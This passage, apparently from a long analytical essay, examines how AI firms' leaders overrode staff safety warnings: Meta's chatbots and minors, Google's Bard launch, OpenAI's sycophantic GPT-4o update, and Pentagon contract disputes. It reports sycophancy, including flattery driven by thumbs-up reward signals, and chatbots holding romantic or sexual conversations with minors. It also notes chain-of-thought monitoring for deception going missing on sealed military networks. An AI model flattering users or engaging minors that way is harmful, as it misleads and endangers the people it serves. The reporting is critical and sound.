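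Stone is right on both points, and the state's summary is too sweeping if it means that Zuckerberg rejected everything the staff proposed. But Stone's reply, as Reuters quotes it, does not cover parental controls or conversations that are romantic but not "explicit". According to the messages, staff were working in March 2024 on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

Meta's complaint about selective quotation deserves some weight, because plaintiffs choose the documents that help them. But Meta holds the rest and could publish anything that changes the picture. Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that the state had earlier alleged that Meta refused to hand over all its chatbot records, while Meta said they were irrelevant to the case. A company can have sound legal reasons for resisting such a request, but resisting makes it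 harder for outsiders to check whether the quotation was selective.

### What the rules allowed

A Meta document setting standards for its chatbots allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," Reuters reported in August 2025. An extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre shows that the standards also allowed descriptions of a child's attractiveness, though chatbots could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

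*Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* reports that Meta's chief ethicist had approved these rules, along with legal, public policy and engineering staff. Unlike most of the ethics workers in the interview studies, the chief ethicist had the power to approve or refuse the rules.

Stone told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", as quoted by Zeteo, and that Meta had removed them. He said the company's policies prohibited sexualised content about children and sexual role play between adults and minors. Meta may well have had a stricter policy that the standards contradicted. But several departments had approved the document, so the error can't have been the fault of one careless employee.

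It is unclear how much Zuckerberg contributed to this. Reuters also reported that he had pushed for more engaging chatbots after earlier, more cautious designs seemed boring. *Meta backtracks* says that the company would not comment on his role in the rules. Pushing for more engaging chatbots is different from approving a particular sentence about children, but it could easily have influenced the people who wrote that sentence.

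The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with users of any age. Employees in several departments had raised concerns, according to People of Color in Tech's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexually Explicit Conversations With Underage Users* (2025). Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University and an expert witness for the state, later cited internal tests in which chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, as NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports. That figure was the worst result, and Meta had reportedly not released the product it tested. Companies run such tests to find faults before release, so a bad result does not by itself show that a product on the market is bad.

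Some people outside the company had asked for much more than parental controls. In September 2025 Senator Edward Markey urged Zuckerberg to keep minors off Meta's chatbots altogether, a request he said he had first made in 2023 (Markey, 2025). In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial began, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version. This temporary measure was stricter than the off switch its staff had wanted two years earlier. The approaching trial and public criticism probably contributed to the decision.

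### The New Mexico trials

The chatbots were a small part of the case. Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico's investigators created a social media profile of a fake teenage girl in 2023. The state sued Meta that December, before Meta released the companions. The state mainly accused Meta of making false claims about safety and of designing its platforms in ways that addicted children and exposed them to sexual exploitation.

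The court divided the case into two trials, the first in February and March 2026 and the second in May 2026, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty was $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms, so its verdict does not settle who refused parental controls for chatbots, or why.

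Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second trial without a jury. The state asked for $953 million to repair the harm to young people (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air or water, and that teenagers also used other companies' platforms. Before the trial, it had warned that it might have to withdraw from New Mexico if it could not find a workable answer to the state's demands. Torrez dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt.

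In August Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million. He also ordered new protections, which Hay, Knauth and Jones describe in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (2026). For five years, Meta must prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults there from using chatbots to simulate or discuss sexual interactions with a child. Sinha and Davis had asked for part of this in January 2024. Meta must report on its compliance twice a year, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

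Meta said it would appeal both decisions and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers. Torrez expected an appeal to last months or years and planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. In October 2026, Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* still put the total from the two trials at $942 million.

The $25 billion penalty in that headline comes from another New Mexico lawsuit, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. The jury found that Meta had lied wilfully 26 times, about hate speech and misinformation as well as privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury ruled on the company's public statements, not on the integrity staff's proposals. Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal.

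Biedscheid refused some of the state's other requests. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited the First Amendment and Section 230, a law that protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, as reasons he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm or to features such as endless scrolling. If higher courts agree, a judge can make Meta restrict what its chatbots say to a child, but probably cannot make it adopt a ranking change like the one Stepanov took to Zuckerberg in 2020.

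## Chatbots launched over testers' objections: Bard and GPT-4o

Someone testing a chatbot shortly before its release may have only a few bad answers to show, or a feeling that something is wrong, whereas Facebook's integrity staff could support their proposals with data from experiments. Google's leadership released Bard in March 2023 after employees had warned that it gave dangerous answers. In April 2025, OpenAI's leadership released an update to ChatGPT that some of its expert testers had doubts about, and withdrew it within days.

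### Google's years of caution

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's leadership had repeatedly refused to release chatbots that its engineers thought were ready. One was Meena, which the engineer Daniel De Freitas started as a side project and Google described in a 2020 research paper. His team wanted at least a limited release. Leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business.

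The researcher Noam Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas pressed Google to give outside researchers access, build LaMDA into its voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. Google ran experiments with the assistant but did not release the chatbot to the public. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked them to stay but did not promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found their own chatbot company.

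In this dispute leadership was more cautious than its technical staff, and it lost two leading researchers over it. But caution also protected the business. People familiar with the company told the Journal that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising, the source of most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue. In December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told staff that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Pichai has since put more weight on safety. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast that LaMDA could still give dangerous or inconsistent answers and needed more training on human feedback.

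The two reasons are compatible, since a dangerous answer would also have embarrassed Google. However, they favor different decisions once a rival releases a chatbot. LaMDA's answers were no safer in December 2022 than in October, but Google stood to lose much more by waiting.

### The review of Bard

That December, Google's leadership declared a "code red". It decided that the public might forgive the faults of a product it called an "experiment", according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents.

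After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives at a meeting to speed up AI projects. Jen Gennai, who attended, directed Responsible Innovation, the team that checked products against Google's AI principles. She later described the meeting to her staff in a recording that the New York Times reviewed. She summarized Walker's message as "This is the company priority", followed by "Let's get in line", according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a repost of the Times report. Some executives replied that they would keep their safety standards.

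Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Gennai told her team in December that child safety still had to reach 100%, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" for fairness might be enough to launch.

One employee who tried Bard wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another wrote that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong.

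In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed this recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. She replied that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. They approved a limited launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers, and Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

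Gennai seems to accept that the recommendation was removed and to dispute only whether she downplayed the risks. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle that. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, a former employee rejected her claim that demonstration products don't usually go through such a review, but this is one anonymous source.

Even if she is right about the rule, it had a bad effect, because senior leaders received a list of risks but may not have learned that the reviewers thought Bard should wait. Leadership also decides which products to call experiments, so under this rule it can remove the reviewers' recommendation by calling a product an experiment.

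In Google's defense, it limited Bard's first release, and some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But the testers' objections were unusually easy to check. Anyone at Google could have asked Bard about scuba diving, shown the answers to an instructor and repeated the test after each fix.

### Moving the reviewers

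WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Gennai's team moved to Google's global affairs division in 2022. Google said the move would centralise oversight of its products, but some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers. By early 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, according to OODA Loop's summary of the article. Google promised that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

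That year Google moved other responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was transferring a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. The transfer brings the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and worse at finding risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access.

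The reason Google gave in 2024 is a strong argument against the transfer. The transfer may have one advantage, because reviewers outside the laboratory do not report to the people whose models they assess. But the two employees who reviewed Bard already worked in global affairs, and Google still did not follow their recommendation.

### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

OpenAI's case is better documented, mainly because the company published two accounts of its mistake. The developer and blogger Simon Willison called the short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025).

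GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at a time when 500 million people used the chatbot every week. Sycophancy in a model means pursuing people's approval at the expense of everything else, such as accuracy. OpenAI found that the April update not only flattered users but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores come from reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

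The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It is a problem when people like an answer that is bad for them. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. The model can give a frank answer or a flattering one, and two signals score each answer from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Main signal | Predicted user rating | Total with 20% of the weight on ratings | Total with 40% on ratings |
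| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The frank answer is well ahead at 20%, but at 40% the flattering answer is slightly ahead, and training will push the model towards it over many such questions. This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. The user clicks the button right after reading the answer, long before the business fails.

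The example also shows how OpenAI could test each change separately and see no harm. Suppose the ratings get 20% of the weight, and a second change favours agreeable answers equally. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but the two together have the same effect as the 40% column. OpenAI thinks something like this happened. Its engineers had tested improvements to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

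### What the tests covered

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before the launch.

| Check | What it measured | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No launch test specifically for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do direct harm, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Harm to an ordinary user who hears too much agreement |
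| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and usage, among a small number of users | Whether the answers that users liked were good for them |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in long use, known as a "vibe check" | It produced impressions rather than a score |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks will probably get more of them in a test, whether by being useful or by flattering people. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its ranking by the same point system that had favoured angry posts.

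*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes the same weeks based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and some anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful. A version that staff called HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

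HH did worse on the vibe check. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said it felt off, according to a team member. HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, but that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack messaging channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers named the problem on Slack but not in their formal results. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The company therefore had at least a general warning, and a specific one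 if the three employees are right.

### The decision, and what an impression is worth

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and it now calls this "the wrong call". OpenAI does not say in its post who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

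OpenAI had expected HH to be a subtle update and had not announced it in advance, so holding it back would have delayed its improvements without breaking any public promise. In many of the launches described in the interview studies, by contrast, a fixed date took precedence over the review.

OpenAI's original reasoning has some merit. Impressions vary from one tester to another, and people who know a product well often dislike any change to it. If a company stopped every update that felt odd to someone, it would rarely improve its product. Measured results should usually outweigh an impression when both concern the same thing, for instance when a tester thinks a model has got worse at arithmetic but it does at least as well as before on a thousand arithmetic problems.

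But no launch test measured sycophancy, so the good results in mathematics and coding provided almost no evidence about it. The A/B result may even have been a bad sign. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible updates are too flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 of those and 180 of the other 900. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a one in four chance of being too flattering. Now suppose users in an A/B test like 90% of the flattering updates and 60% of the others. Of the updates that worried testers, 54 flattering ones and 108 others pass, so the chance that one of these is too flattering rises to one in three.

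With these invented numbers, two out of three such updates would still be fine, so a tester's unease is a poor reason to reject an update permanently but a strong reason to delay it while someone finds the cause. Staff could have written a few hundred prompts containing bad plans, false beliefs and unjustified anger, then counted how often HH agreed with them and how often the existing model did. This was clearly feasible, because Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. OpenAI's account presents a choice between launching and withholding the update. It omits the option of delaying the launch to run such a test, which would have had smaller downsides than either.

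How long a company delays a launch should depend on the harm that testers suspect and how easily the company could reverse it. OpenAI can replace a model in about a day, but it can't undo decisions that users have already made on the model's advice. With 500 million weekly users, even a rare effect reaches many people.

By the same standard, the warnings about Bard deserved more weight than those about HH, because Google employees had pointed to specific dangerous answers, and the problems with those answers were clear without a new test.

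### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took around 24 hours.

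Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says it was one from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, because an older one would have lost recent gains in science, mathematics and coding. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced. But Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the Times account is correct, OpenAI removed the most flattering version but accepted milder sycophancy to keep a more capable model.

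The company promised several changes to its launch review:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch.
- It would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the review, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.
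- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The second promise addresses the mistake most directly but is also the hardest to verify. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or how strongly, and outsiders rarely hear about an update that a company decides not to release.

### What staff knew, and what changed

Some warnings came before HH. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

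In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But the finding was a reason to be careful about counting frequent visits in favour of an update. OpenAI also had research projects on emotional reliance, but none was yet part of the launch review.

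Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concerns went back to 2020, when she tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Her concerns show that staff understood the general danger of chatbots that keep people talking, but not that anyone predicted the faults of HH.

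By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died by suicide on 11 April. HH played no part in his death, because it was released about two weeks later. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In a lawsuit about HH, the Slack channel would probably be the most useful evidence, because its dated messages would show who had identified the sycophancy before the launch.

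In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to contradict delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began to search conversations for signs of self-harm. In a sample taken after the release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million, but this figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse.

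There is stronger evidence that the models improved than that leadership changed how it makes decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not describe any launch that OpenAI stopped because of a tester's impression. They do report new pressure in the other direction, from users who found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

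That month Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, which the company could reach by making the chatbot either more useful or more flattering.

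## Military contracts and government pressure on safeguards

Google's leadership could have held back Bard, and OpenAI's could have delayed HH, without asking anyone outside the company. Leaders have less freedom when the customer is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department can insist that a company drop a safeguard, and the government can punish it for refusing. In 2026 Anthropic's leadership refused, and the government punished the company. Two months later, Google's leadership accepted broad terms against the wishes of hundreds of Google employees.

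### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2018 Google's leaders came under pressure from their own staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google was supplying software to the programme, and about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work. Leadership decided not to renew the contract. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms.

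The principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* by Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned in 2026 (Turner, 2026). DeepMind's founders had gone further in 2014, when they sold the laboratory to Google on the condition that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. In 2018 the laboratory, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

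On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. He argued that companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and he later told staff that the principles had not changed. Google now apparently asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that a company that decides case by case has not committed itself to anything.

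In Google's defence, a review of each contract can catch a harmful project that no list anticipated. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for one drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. But executives make these judgements in private, so employees can't check them the way they could check a contract against a published list.

The Maven protest also affected Google's later business. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract eight years earlier.

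### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the blogger Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the contract restricted some uses, which is normal for defence suppliers.

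In a new AI strategy issued in January 2026, the department told its officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that this clause makes the government, rather than the supplier, responsible for managing the risks. It also criticises the strategy for treating testing and other oversight as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. Turner writes that contractors had 180 days, until 8 July, to accept the clause.

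The department asked Anthropic to renegotiate. Zvi, who relies partly on private sources, writes that Anthropic was willing to loosen some of its restrictions but insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that kill without a human taking part in the decision. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to concede.

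He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Platformer reports that the administration also threatened to use a wartime production law to force the company to cooperate. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be treating Claude as both essential and too dangerous to buy.

That Thursday, Anthropic announced that it would keep both restrictions. Researchers at rival companies later signed a court brief calling its technical and policy concerns legitimate. Anthropic's leadership defended the restrictions itself, at a cost much larger than one contract, whereas in most of the earlier cases staff proposed a safeguard and leadership declined it because of the cost.

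### Penalties and lawsuits

Between 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. Judge Rita Lin lists these measures in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and describes the record supporting the government's justification as "slim".

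The ban on contractors using Claude was the most dangerous measure for Anthropic, because many of its large cloud and business customers also work for the military. Turner writes that Hegseth dropped the demand that contractors stop using Claude altogether, but that the uncertainty had probably already done harm.

Anthropic estimates that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera and Reuters. The penalties did not ruin the company, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract.

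Because the government had used two separate laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
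| Had the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In late March, Lin had blocked the measures before her while the case continued, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to do the same. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

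Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority in the appeals court's September decision relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Department of War to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also ruled that the law did not require a hostile motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require one.

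The government dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. The court found that training the model and being able in theory to supply updates was enough to uphold the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm adds that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals. So the way a company trains its model can be a supply chain risk, even if the company never changes the model after delivery.

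This reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic. All developers train their models to refuse some requests, and none can predict exactly which ones a model will refuse. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies to every large language model, including those the Pentagon kept using.

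Seventeen former national security officials raised a similar objection in October, when they asked the full appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court had agreed that the department skipped a required procedure, but called the omission harmless.

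Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because, in three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the president. Until the court decides, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's ruling stops it from enforcing the broader measures.

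### Who decides what the military may do

The government's central argument is that an elected government, not a software supplier, should decide which lawful operations its forces carry out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks a supplier the military depends on creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Trump put it more bluntly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government.

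The argument has merit because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work, and because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. Some people who dislike the Pentagon's plans also distrust limits set by companies. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* points out that a new chief executive or board could quietly drop Anthropic's restrictions, and that shareholders may prefer the revenue. It cites Anthropic's weakened Responsible Scaling Policy as a sign that voluntary commitments don't last long.

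However, "lawful" is a weak limit when legislators have not considered what AI can do. An agency could buy location data for a million phones from a data broker and ask a model to list everyone who probably attended a protest. Each step may be legal, partly because such a search used to take more analysts than any agency could afford. The government's own lawyers also decide, often in secret, whether an operation is legal. Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a poor reason to order contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic.

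The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on those two uses would have had little effect on the Pentagon's plans for the time being, and the dispute was mainly about who has the final say over how the military uses Claude.

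Anthropic presents the dispute as being about two uses, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic's general terms forbid more than it insisted on in the negotiations. The original contract would help to settle this. The same article says the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, so the department's commanders evidently found it reliable enough for at least some uses.

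### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and said the agreement protected the same limits. Google's agreement, which covers classified work, became public on 27 April. The main terms of both agreements can be compared with Anthropic's position, although none of the three companies' full contracts is public.

| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance in the United States |
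| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, position in February 2026 | Lawful uses outside its restrictions | Not without a human in the decision to kill | Not allowed |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | The system may not direct them independently where law or official rules require human control | Excluded, according to OpenAI |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Restricted, including target selection, unless there is appropriate human oversight and control | Restricted |

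The wording for OpenAI comes from a newsletter by inrearkansas, *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*. The wording for Google comes from IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, which relays a BBC report. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on existing rules, so, unlike Anthropic's, it would weaken if the government relaxed them.

Google's limits look closer to Anthropic's than OpenAI's do, but Turner thinks they are the weakest of the three. He says the contract states only that the military "should not" use the model in these ways, and that this wording is not binding. He was not a lawyer on the deal, but he worked on alternative wording with experts in military law. Google's public replies quoted in these reports don't address whether the limits are binding.

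Even a binding limit may be hard to enforce. According to Lawfare, much of the reporting suggests the companies are using "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules. These agreements give the parties whatever protections and dispute procedures they negotiated. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, has questioned what OpenAI could do, since a government contractor can't simply quit a contract after a breach.

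To enforce its terms, a company also has to be able to detect violations. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little information about them. Managers had reassured staff that the military would only get access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model. With ordinary customers, Google can scan those requests on its own servers. Turner guesses that for classified work, Google installs the model on servers inside a sealed military network, where Google can't see the requests.

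This affects more than the two disputed uses. Google's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of deception. Turner argues that nobody on a sealed military network is likely to be trained to do this. The military could train its own staff, so Google would not need to read military secrets. But he fears that, by default, a safeguard Google's researchers consider important would be missing from one of the places where a misbehaving model could do the most damage.

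### Alex Turner's counterproposal

Turner's account is unusual because he wrote a complete alternative to the agreement, took it to named executives and described what happened. He began in January 2026, after federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agents' department. A few weeks later, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and he tried to stop Google from accepting the demand that Anthropic faced.

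He wrote a 25-page framework in his own time, some of it on vacation days, and published a general version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026). It contains two standards:

- A human must exercise appropriate control over each decision to use force. The standard allows automatic defences against incoming missiles, as well as logistics and planning.
- Nobody may use the AI to profile individuals from bulk data unless there is already a specific reason to investigate them. This would forbid the phone-data search described above.

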